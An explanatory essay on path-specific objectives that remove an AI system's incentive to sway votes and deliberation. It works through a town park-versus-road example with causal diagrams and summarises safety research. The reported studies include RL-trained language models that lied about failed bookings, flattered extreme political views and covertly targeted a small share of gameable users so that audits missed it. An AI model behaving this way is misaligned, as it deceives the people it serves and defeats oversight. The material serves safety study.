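# Path-specific objectives that ignore an AI's influence on votes and deliberations

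## Background: how serving a vote can reward changing it

A path-specific objective scores an AI system on the effects of its actions along some causal paths and leaves out the effects along others. AI safety researchers proposed such objectives for systems that can raise their scores by changing the people they serve. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, list them as a suggested method for ethical content recommenders. Voting raises a similar problem, because an AI that helps a group carry out a collective decision may score higher if the group decides something else, and it may be able to bring that about. A path-specific objective for this case would leave out whatever the AI gained by influencing people's votes or their deliberation, meaning the exchange of information and argument by which they form the opinions they vote on. No published experiment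 appears to have tried this on a vote, but a general theory of incentives applies to it, and researchers have run experiments on similar cases.

People already use AI in public decisions. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* analyses 50 uses from 22 countries, mostly ad hoc or in pilot projects. The most common are translation, virtual assistants and sorting people's contributions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) reported that voters had chatbots compare candidates ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor and filled out his ballot with the chatbot Claude in under half an hour.

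A chatbot of this kind need not gain anything from the result. The trouble starts when its score depends on what the voters choose.

### The park and the road

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses among possible actions to get a high score. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action given what it observes. A reward is a number the agent receives for what happens, and the agent's designers choose what earns one. Because the agent rarely knows how things will turn out, training pushes it toward the policy with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities.

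Suppose a town votes on whether to turn a plot of land into a park or a road. An AI briefs the voters and then carries out the result. It scores 6 for a finished park and 10 for a finished road. The designers didn't mean the AI to take sides, but perhaps they counted hours saved in traffic and had no good way to measure the value of a shady place to sit.

The AI can give a neutral briefing or slant it toward the road. After a neutral briefing the park wins with probability 0.7, after a slanted one with probability 0.2. Slanting costs the AI 0.5 points, say for the extra work. The expected scores are:

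- neutral briefing: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2
- slanted briefing: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.7

So the AI slants, because slanting moves a probability of 0.5 from the 6-point result to the 10-point result. This gains it 2 points on average, so it would slant whenever doing so lost it fewer than 2 points.

The AI in this story builds what the town voted for. Rewarding it only for obeying the vote would not remove its incentive to influence the vote. If it scored one point for completing whichever project won, it would still gain from a vote for the project that is easier to complete.

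### Finding the incentive in a diagram

With only two briefings and two results, the incentive is easy to see. For larger systems, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to find such incentives from a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects, never in a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes stand for the parts of its score, and no arrow leaves them. The remaining variables are chance nodes, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. An arrow into a decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses. Benthall and Lujan (2026) extended this family of models to decisions that recur over time in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. They draw decisions as rectangles, chance nodes as circles and utilities as diamonds.

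The town needs four nodes. The briefing is a rectangle, the vote and the finished project are circles, and the score is a diamond. The arrows are:

```
briefing → vote → finished project → score
briefing → score   (the cost of slanting)
```

Building is also an action, so strictly the AI makes two decisions. The diagram treats the second as fixed in advance, with the AI building whichever option wins the vote. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as one of two ways to apply a single-decision theory to several decisions, but warn that it is not always a good model because policies adapt.

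The arrows show only which variables depend on which. To calculate probabilities, each circle and diamond also needs a function that determines its value from its direct causes and random factors outside the diagram. For the vote, those factors could be represented by ten equally likely moods of the town. In moods 1 and 2 the park wins whatever the briefing, in moods 3 to 7 it wins only after a neutral briefing, and in moods 8 to 10 the road wins whatever the briefing. The park then wins with probability 0.7 after a neutral briefing and 0.2 otherwise, though other arrangements would give the same probabilities.

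The notation do(X = x) means an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x. It replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Under do(vote = park), the AI scores 6 after a neutral briefing and 5.5 after a slanted one. Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose the AI picked its briefing by tossing a fair coin. Someone who learns that the park won the vote should put the chance of a neutral briefing at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. If the council instead threw out the ballots and chose the park itself, the chance would stay at 50%, because the council's choice is no evidence about the briefing.

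An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can affect that variable and changing it is a means to a better score. Everitt and colleagues make this exact with a hypothetical. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, but let X take the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else still follows the agent's actual decision. Write X_d for that value of X and U for the score. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed,

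E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the score, the incentive is there. In the town, the first copy is the briefing that voters hear and the second determines whether the AI pays for slanting:

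| Briefing that voters hear | Briefing that the AI pays for | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 7.2 |
| slanted | slanted | 8.7 |
| neutral | slanted | 6.7 |
| slanted | neutral | 9.2 |

The optimal policy is to slant the briefing, which gives an expected score of 8.7 points. If the voters heard the neutral briefing but the AI still lost the 0.5 points for slanting, the expected score would drop to 6.7. Because these scores differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive over the vote. Slanting adds 2 points through the vote and subtracts 0.5 points outside it.

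The arithmetic is often unnecessary. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path from briefing to vote to finished project to score is one example. Such a path is necessary because without it, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the score, so swapping in another value of X_d does not change the score. To prove that the path is sufficient, they show how to choose functions that produce the incentive in any diagram that has one.

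A path in the diagram means that it "admits" an incentive: some set of numbers would create one, though the actual numbers may not. If the park and the road both scored 8, the diagram would be the same, but the AI would gain nothing by changing the vote.

The test also excludes some things one might expect it to include. Rain on polling day might keep the park's supporters at home, so the AI would score higher if it could make it rain. Rain therefore has what the literature calls value of control, but the AI has no instrumental control incentive over it because no arrow leads from the briefing to the weather. A slanted briefing might also set neighbours against each other. If nothing in the score depends on that, the test excludes it as a side effect, which is a change the agent causes without gaining any score from it.

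The method requires someone to already know the causal structure, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that it is often unclear which nodes are the right ones for a given training setup, and that an agent may fail to act on an incentive for reasons such as too little data or training. Experiments are needed to show whether real systems act on incentives like the one in the town.

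### What trained systems have done

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on language models, which predates today's systems by some generations. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, and was trained on those labels. This cycle was repeated until the reward stopped rising. The simulated users talked about personal problems, booked trips, sought advice on a risky action, or asked political questions. These four kinds of use were divided into 28 scenarios with 128,000 different openings in all.

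In most of these settings, the model showed almost no harmful behaviour at first, but within a few rounds it learned to do whatever earned the thumbs-up. When the booking tool returned an error, which the user could not see, the model claimed that the booking had gone through or cast doubt on the trip. It encouraged drug use and theft when the user wanted encouragement. On political questions, it came to agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

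In one variation, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the personal-problems setting "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win a thumbs-up from them. The model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It then showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. In a close vote, an AI may need to sway only 2% of the voters, and an auditor who sampled a few hundred briefings could easily miss the slanted ones. Applying the result to votes is an extrapolation, since no one in the experiment voted on anything. Williams and colleagues themselves also call the risky-advice setting unrealistic.

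In a later experiment with simulated votes, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write campaign statements from the biographies of real congressional candidates. A model wrote two statements for each candidate, and 20 simulated voters, each with a persona, chose between them. In the simpler training method, the model learned from the statement that the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the voters thought of both statements. El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on 1,024 new candidates, and used GPT-4o to check the statements for disinformation and populist rhetoric.

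| Model and training | Win rate above an even 50% | Statements with disinformation | Statements with populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, preferred statements | +2.41 points | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 points | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, preferred statements | +4.16 points | 6.41% | 24.45% |
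| Llama, text feedback | +4.87 points | 6.41% | 24.97% |

Disinformation increased in every case, but only by between one and two statements in a hundred. El and Zou tested human participants' responses only to the sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, so how real voters would respond to the campaign statements is unknown. Their models also had an easier task than the town's AI, because they were trained directly to win votes, whereas the town's AI would have to learn that the vote is a step toward a finished road.

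Companies have met a milder form of the problem outside the laboratory. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 ChatGPT update. Its early assessment was that this may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company says that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on commercial chatbots, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or keep talking. Their predictions agreed well with other measures of quality, but they failed as a direct training target, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up when saying thanks or good night at the end of a conversation, so a chatbot can earn a high prediction through pleasantries. The developers now use these models only to help rank candidate answers.

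### Why not penalize bad votes?

Taking points off for an unwanted result can reverse the AI's incentive to influence the vote without removing it. Suppose the town council thinks that a road would be a mistake and subtracts 7 points for one. A road now earns 3 points and a park still earns 6, so the AI stops slanting toward the road. But if the AI can raise the park's chances from 0.7 to 0.95 by slanting the other way, and again loses 0.5 points for doing so, its expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.35. It therefore slants toward the park.

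A smaller penalty would work better. With these numbers, any penalty between 3 and 6 points leaves the AI with no net gain from slanting in either direction, because the two results are then worth nearly the same to it. But finding that range requires knowing both scores and how far each kind of slant moves the voters. The less the AI gives up by slanting, the more the range shrinks toward exactly 4 points. A 4-point penalty makes the AI indifferent between the two results and doesn't reflect any judgement about roads.

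If the penalty is meant to be a judgement, someone has to decide which votes are bad. That may be possible for a few votes. Most people would agree that a majority should not vote away a minority's rights, and constitutions already stop majorities from making some such decisions. But the town votes on parks and roads because its people disagree about which is better, and whoever sets the penalty has answered that question for them. The AI then gains by pushing the voters toward that answer. Researchers would call the vote a delicate state, a part of the world for which a good reward is hard to write and which deliberate influence easily harms.

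One could penalize influence on the vote but not the result. Carroll and colleagues mention heavy penalties on influence as a possible way to remove an incentive, but such a penalty needs a baseline for how people would have been otherwise. Their opinions before the AI acted are a poor baseline, since people change their minds without being manipulated, often for the better. Suppose the park would win with probability 0.5 if nobody briefed the town, and the neutral briefing raises that to 0.7, presumably because voters learned something. A penalty on all influence would also penalize this briefing, and if the penalty were large enough, the AI would do best by saying nothing useful.

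Penalizing only the slanted briefings requires someone, or another AI, to recognise them. Williams and colleagues tried something similar by using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the judge was worse at catching. In the personal-problems and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the total, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

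Everitt and colleagues take a different approach in their own example, a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks. In the original design, the posts can affect clicks by changing the user's opinions, so the system may gain by changing them. The redesigned score replaces actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system can then raise its score by choosing posts the user would like, but not by changing the user's opinions, and no one has to specify which opinions are bad. This works only if the predictions concern the user as they were before the system influenced them, and Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts offered one at a time. The corresponding change in the town would be to score the briefing as if the vote had a result that the briefing could not affect.

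## Delicate state and the objective that ignores it

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this kind of redesign into a general method. They divide the agent's surroundings into a robust state, S, which the agent may use as a means to its score, and a delicate state, Z, which it should not use that way. For the town, Z would include the vote, and S would include the building site, the machinery and the budget.

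Their examples of delicate state include a reader's preferences and the physical machinery that computes an agent's reward. They also suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. They do not model a vote, so the town example applies their definitions to a new case.

### What makes a state delicate

A state is delicate when it is both subtle, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to write, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A bridge is manipulable, since someone could set out to wreck it, but it is not delicate, because a simple penalty for damage is a good enough reward.

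Farquhar and colleagues point out that even when a subtle state is left out of the reward, incentives to control it emerge when Z and S interact. The town's score, for instance, did not include the vote, but the AI still had an incentive to influence it.

They give five reasons why a state might be subtle, and some of these fit votes much better than others.

The values of the state may be *not ordered*, meaning that no sound ethical ranking of them exists or that it would be wrong to write one into a machine. The vote on the park is a clear example.

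Sometimes a ranking exists but is too *vague* for anyone to trust the designers to write it down properly. This is more of a problem for deliberation than for the vote. Most people would prefer a town meeting that hears both sides to one that acts on a rumour, but that preference is hard to turn into a number. Scoring voters on the facts they can recall would reward drilling them, and scoring them on how often they change their minds would reward confusing them.

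A reward can also be *unenforceable*. If Z is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that changes Z may also remove the punishment for changing it. Unlike a vote on a park, a vote on whether to keep the AI or how to score it can affect the AI's score in this way. For example, an AI that slanted its briefing before a vote on the penalty for slanting might escape the penalty.

Some rewards are *illegal* to pursue. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an asset's market price, since deliberately influencing it may count as market manipulation. The law gives weaker support for treating votes as delicate, and that support varies with the country and the method of influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities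 only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A one-sided leaflet about a park would probably be legal.

The last reason is *structural*. Designers may decline to reward an agent for Z because they want to keep roles separate. Judges, for example, may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. Even if somebody proved that parks are better than roads, the town could still want its voters to decide which one the AI builds. This reason and the lack of an agreed ranking together make the best case for calling a vote subtle.

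Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could manipulate people's views and actions in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The questions covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. A control group instead turned over cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave a final view and could act on it, in one task by committing money. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people moved, so an auditor who counted such tactics in the town's briefings could misjudge their effect on the vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026)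 also reports that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour, whereas almost all earlier studies had measured attitudes. Neither study involved a binding vote, but together they make it hard to argue that AI cannot influence voters.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They also draw a parallel with computer systems, where making users type out a command in full before it deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants the files gone, while a secret password guards against both. Their method is for systems like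 the puzzle box, which are easy to damage deliberately but seldom damaged by accident.

In "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives", Farquhar, Carey and Everitt hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people manage to think for themselves despite influences pulling them in many directions. A single counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that a state is stable, and they treat stability as a matter of degree.

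### Effects along chosen paths

The mathematics comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A standard example is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. A trial that simply compared women on and off the pill would mix the two effects, so measuring the pill's direct effect on clotting requires separating them. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes the path-specific effect of a cause along a path as roughly how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the change travelled only along that path.

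Pearl distinguishes two ways to isolate a direct effect by holding the variable in the middle fixed. In his example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may alter how the drug works. The controlled direct effect is what the drug does when every patient takes the same dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is what it does when each patient takes the dose they would have taken without the drug. In the town, the controlled version corresponds to the council decreeing a park. In the natural version, the town votes as it would have voted after some reference briefing, so the result still depends on the town's mood. Farquhar and colleagues build on the natural version.

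Let x be the action under study, x\* the reference action and Y the outcome. Write Z_x\* for the value that Z would have under x\*. Then

natural direct effect = E[Y under x, with Z at Z_x\*] − E[Y under x\*]

natural indirect effect = E[Y under x\*, with Z at Z_x] − E[Y under x\*]

Here the neutral briefing is the reference, the slanted briefing is the action, and the AI's score is the outcome. The mixed cases worked out earlier, in which the voters hear one briefing and the AI's score includes the deduction for the other, give a direct effect of 6.7 − 7.2 = −0.5 and an indirect effect of 9.2 − 7.2 = 2. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the test for a control incentive amounts to checking whether an indirect effect of this kind is nonzero under every optimal policy. A score that counts only the direct effect therefore removes the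 indirect effect that the test detects.

The two effects sum to the total gain of 1.5 here because slanting subtracts the same amount whichever project wins. In general, they need not sum to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment helps him only if he has taken aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the treatment does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment works. Something similar could happen in the town. Suppose the AI publishes building plans that make a road cheaper and so win some voters over to it. If the plans change the result, a score that leaves out their effect on the vote includes none of the saving, because the town would have chosen the park without the plans.

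For larger diagrams, Pearl defines the effect by choosing a set of arrows g along which influence may travel. Each variable keeps its original function, but the function gets a mixture of inputs. Causes that reach the variable through an arrow in g enter at their new values, and the remaining causes enter at the values they would have had under x\*. In symbols, the function f for a variable becomes

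f(causes linked in g, other causes as under x\*, u),

where u stands for the random factors. The path-specific effect is the total effect of moving from x\* to x in this altered model.

In the town, it is enough to deactivate the arrow from the briefing to the vote. The function for the vote then always receives "neutral", while the function for the score receives the briefing the AI actually wrote. The vote can still vary, because the town prefers parks on some days and roads on others. Similarly, if the manufacturer in Pearl's example removes the drug's tendency to cause headaches, people still get headaches for other reasons.

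Medical researchers have also treated such an effect as something to maximize. The benefit of HIV drugs depends both on their chemistry and on whether patients keep taking them. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) shows how to choose each patient's treatment for its chemical effect, with adherence held at some reference level. The resulting choice is useful in a clinic that can bring adherence to that level. The town has no comparable way to bring the vote to its reference level, so its AI would be scored on a hypothetical vote while the town lived with the result of the real one.

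### Computing the score

Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective as the path-specific effect of an action on the agent's total score. Let a be the action and ā (read "a-bar") the default action, which plays the part of Pearl's reference. Let π be the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and ε the random factors. They prove that the objective equals, up to a constant,

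U(ε) under a and then π, with Z at the values it would have had under ā.

The constant is the expected score under the default action. It is the same for every a, so it does not affect which action comes out best.

The cut removes every arrow into Z from the agent's action and from S. If it removed only the arrows from the action, the AI could still influence the voters through the robust state, perhaps by parking its diggers on the plot before polling day. Arrows out of Z stay in place, so the score still depends on a vote, but one that the AI's briefing cannot affect.

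The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action. Here it is the neutral briefing.
2. Simulate the delicate state under that default. In seven of the town's ten equally likely moods the park wins, and in the other three the road wins.
3. Insert the simulated result, the assumed vote, wherever the score depends on the vote.
4. Score each available action with the assumed vote in place, and train the agent to pick the best.

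Step 4 requires working out what the AI would have earned under the assumed vote, even when the town actually voted the other way.

| Town's mood | Vote after a slanted briefing | Assumed vote | Old score for slanting | New score for slanting | New score for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | park | park | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 3–7 | road | park | 9.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 8–10 | road | road | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
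| Average | | | 8.7 | 6.7 | 7.2 |

The two scores for slanting differ only in moods 3 to 7, where the slanted briefing changes the result. Under the old score, slanting earned the AI 4 extra points in each of those moods. Under the new score, it loses half a point and gains nothing, so the AI stays neutral. The graphical test leads to the same conclusion. No path in the altered diagram runs from the briefing through the vote to the score, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive over the vote.

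This holds only if the AI cannot influence the assumed vote. Farquhar and colleagues require that the assumed vote not depend, even indirectly, on anything the AI's action affects. If the town's programmers estimated it from an opinion poll taken after the briefing, the AI could raise its score by influencing the poll results, and the incentive would return.

The neutral briefing's 0.5-point lead comes entirely from the points deducted for slanting. Without that deduction, both briefings would score 7.2 and the AI would have no reason to choose either. The objective makes the AI indifferent to its influence on the vote, not averse to it. If slanting instead added 0.1 points, because a one-sided briefing is shorter to write, the slanted briefing would score 7.3. The AI would then choose it, and the park's real chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.2.

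Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, described an earlier, mostly single-step version of ignoring one channel of influence. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other safety proposals fit the same pattern, including the redesigned recommender of Everitt and colleagues, where using a frozen model of the user's preferences amounts to assuming that Z does not change.

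*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", presents a later method that trains an agent on one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval to account for what comes later. Its theoretical analysis uses the same graphical test to prove that the agent has no control incentive over any state after the present one. An AI trained this way would have no such incentive over next week's vote or next year's road. This restriction is much broader than that of a path-specific objective, which can remove the incentive over the vote while keeping the one over the road.

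### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is always open, but the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. A person blocks the short route, next to a river. The delicate state is the person's position, which the agent can change by pushing them into the water to clear the way.

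| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, end | 1 point, end |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | 10 points, end |
| Barge | 0 points, person goes into the river | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the short path, walks through and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed there, so it scores the short path at zero even after barging. It therefore takes the long path and earns 1.

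In a variation, the path-specific agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident. To approximate what the designers really cared about, Farquhar and colleagues also computed what each agent would have scored with an 11-point penalty for barging. This penalty was not part of any agent's reward.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average points | Points as the objective counts them | Points if barging cost 11 |
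|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

After an accident, the clumsy agent takes the short way and collects the 10 points. This is consistent with the objective, because at each decision the agent assumes that the person will stay where they are. It will therefore take the short way if the person is already in the river, but it will not plan to put them there. Taking the short way also improves its final score. After losing 11 points, the agent ends with −1, whereas the long way would leave it at −10.

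An AI that carries out votes needs the same flexibility. Once the town has voted, no later action can change the result, so the AI should build the road if the road won, and collect its 10 points. The comparison is weaker if the AI slanted its briefing by mistake, because a town that discovers what tipped its vote might well want to vote again, whereas the person in the river gains nothing if the agent walks the long way round. Nothing in the objective would lead the AI to offer the town a new vote.

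The method works as the mathematics predicts in the experiment, but Farquhar and colleagues say that a penalty for barging would also have worked there. They kept the setting simple to show the mechanism, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a state that really is hard to reward.

### Incentive, influence and manipulation

People who worry about AI and voting may want the AI to have no incentive to influence the vote, to have no influence on it, or not to manipulate voters. A path-specific objective is designed only to remove the incentive.

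An AI with no instrumental control incentive over the vote can still influence it a lot, as when the neutral briefing raises the park's chances from 0.5 to 0.7. The path-specific objective allows this. An AI that had to avoid all influence would have to keep quiet, or brief the voters and then persuade some of them to change their minds until the park's chances returned to 0.5. This AI would have an instrumental control incentive over the vote, because any penalty for moving the vote creates a path from the briefing through the vote to the score, and the AI can then gain by steering voters back to the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish their aim from that of methods that try to keep parts of the world as they are.

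Whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe, and notes that manipulation is hard to tell from legitimate influence. Akbulut and colleagues add that manipulation always harms a person's decision-making process, even if the attempt fails or happens to leave them better off.

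An AI with a strong incentive to sway a vote need not deceive anyone. Akbulut and colleagues cite a finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that the factual richness of a model's answers did more to persuade people than the model's size or tailoring to the individual. So an AI that earns 4 extra points for a road might tell voters only true facts about traffic. If it didn't disclose the 4 points, Akbulut and colleagues would not count this as rational persuasion, because their definition requires transparent goals, though others might consider it ordinary campaigning.

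The path-specific objective has the advantage that nobody needs to decide whether a briefing is manipulative. It scores a briefing by the reward it would earn if it could not affect the vote. For the same reason, a misleading briefing scores as well as an honest one if it doesn't reduce the AI's reward in some other way. A town that objects to misleading briefings as such will need a separate rule against them and someone able to enforce it.

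### What cutting out a vote requires

Farquhar and colleagues discuss several obstacles to using their method in practice. For a vote, these obstacles imply four conditions, and the definition of the objective implies a fifth.

The designers have to decide whether Z includes only the ballots or also the opinions behind them and the discussions in which people form those opinions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that choosing which variables are delicate is a difficult ethical decision, in addition to the usual uncertainty about which variables to include in the diagram. If Z is too narrow, the AI may still gain by influencing something left out of it. For example, if Z included only the ballots and the score also depended on whether angry residents delayed the building work, the AI would still gain by influencing people's opinions.

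The objective also needs an assumed vote. In the barging world, the agent could assume that the person stays put. But a town voting on a plot of land for the first time has no earlier vote to carry forward, so the designers have to choose another default, and different defaults can give different assumed votes.

They then need a way to estimate what that vote, and the score that goes with it, would have been. In a diagram as simple as the town's, experiments would be enough. Provided that the random factors behind the vote and the score are independent, Pearl's formula takes the difference that slanting makes to the score for each result, and weights it by how often that result follows a neutral briefing:

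0.7 × (5.5 − 6) + 0.3 × (9.5 − 10) = −0.5.

A town could measure both ingredients given enough time, but in many diagrams experiments can't measure the effect along chosen paths. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) works out when experiments fail, using the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In its diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. No experiment can establish how patients would fare on AZT if they took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, and the question blocks only the second path. AZT also causes headaches, but these affect survival only through the painkillers that patients take for them, so an experiment can answer the same question about painkillers.

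The town would run into the pneumonia problem if the briefing moved land prices, and land prices affected both the vote and the cost of building. To remove the incentive, the designers would have to cut the arrow from prices to the vote but keep the one from prices to cost. They would then need to know how the town would have voted at one set of prices while paying another, which never happens in a real town. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, beyond effects of a single time step, the quantities in their method cannot in general come from experiments alone, though a simulation or further assumptions can supply them. They also point out that beliefs are hard to observe. If the designers assume the wrong vote, the AI may prepare for the wrong project, but the error gives it no reason to influence the voters as long as the briefing cannot change that assumption.

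The objective does nothing to prevent side effects on the vote, so they have to be harmless. This is the stability condition again, which failed when the AI slanted its briefing to save 0.1 points. In a second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, with a simulated recommender, users' preferences kept drifting after the incentive to change them was removed.

Finally, the score that remains after the cut has to be worth pursuing. In the town, the briefings' scores now differ only by the points the AI loses for writing each one. Suppose that writing a neutral briefing lowered the score by 0.1 points and that silence didn't lower it. With the assumed vote unchanged, silence would score 7.2 and the neutral briefing 7.1, so the AI would tell the voters nothing. A briefing does good only by helping people decide how to vote, and the objective has cut out that path.

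## Where a vote begins and ends in the diagram

The town's diagram shows the vote as a single circle, but a real vote is a series of events, and an AI could act on any of them. Someone puts a question on the agenda and someone words it. People discuss it, form opinions and decide whether to turn out. They cast ballots, officials count them, and somebody works out what the result requires. Later votes may then confirm the decision or reverse it.

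An abortion dispute in Missouri, unrelated to AI, involved nearly all of these steps. In 2024, 51.6% of voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting a right to abortion. Spoerre (2026), in *Missouri rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up*, reports that Republican lawmakers put the issue back on the ballot for November 2026, arguing that voters had not understood what they approved. According to KCUR's *Missouri ballot measure to overturn abortion rights gets a rewrite* (2025), the official summary of the new measure listed the repeal of "Article I, section 36" without explaining what that section said, and appeals judges rewrote it to name the rights that would end. About 55% of voters rejected the measure. Meanwhile, the courts were still deciding what the 2024 vote required. Spoerre reports that a judge struck down most of about 40 abortion regulations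 but kept a rule that patients see a doctor in person before getting abortion pills. In the same 2026 election, voters also made later reversals harder by requiring 80% of both chambers to agree before lawmakers can ask voters to change an amendment that citizens proposed.

Wording can affect whether people vote on a question as well as what they think about it. The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* summarises a 2022 study in which people who did not understand a ballot question were more likely to reject it or skip it. An AI that gained from a road might therefore defeat the park by describing it in jargon, without persuading anyone.

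A fuller diagram of the town would include at least these arrows:

```
agenda → wording → deliberation → opinions → ballots → tally → mandate → project → score
wording → turnout → ballots
opinions → protests → score
project → later votes → later scores
```

The mandate is what the AI or the officials think the result requires. The AI's actions can affect any stage in the diagram. We can find which incentives remain after a cut by removing the cut arrows and using Everitt and colleagues' test to check which variables still lie on a path from the AI's decision to the score.

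### Three places to cut

The designers could treat only the tally as delicate. They could also include the ballots, the turnout and the opinions behind them, or go further and include the whole deliberation, along with the agenda and wording that shape it. No published work appears to compare these choices for a vote, so the comparison here applies the general definitions to the town.

| What the designers cut out | Paths that stay open | Incentives that can survive |
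|---|---|---|
| Tally only | from the briefing through opinions and protests to the score | agenda, wording, deliberation, opinions |
| Ballots and opinions | from the briefing through deliberation to other parts of the score, such as the cost of meetings | agenda, wording, deliberation |
| Whole deliberation | from the AI's actions through the mandate or the building site to the score | mandate, building site |

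Cutting the tally removes any gain from miscounting ballots. It also removes the gain from persuading voters for the sake of the result. But opinions may affect the score in other ways. Suppose that after a neutral briefing, opponents of the road would block the diggers, costing the AI 3 points whenever it builds one. After a slanted briefing, nobody minds enough to do so. With the tally assumed to be what it would have been after a neutral briefing, the expected scores are:

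- neutral briefing: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 6.3
- slanted briefing: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.7

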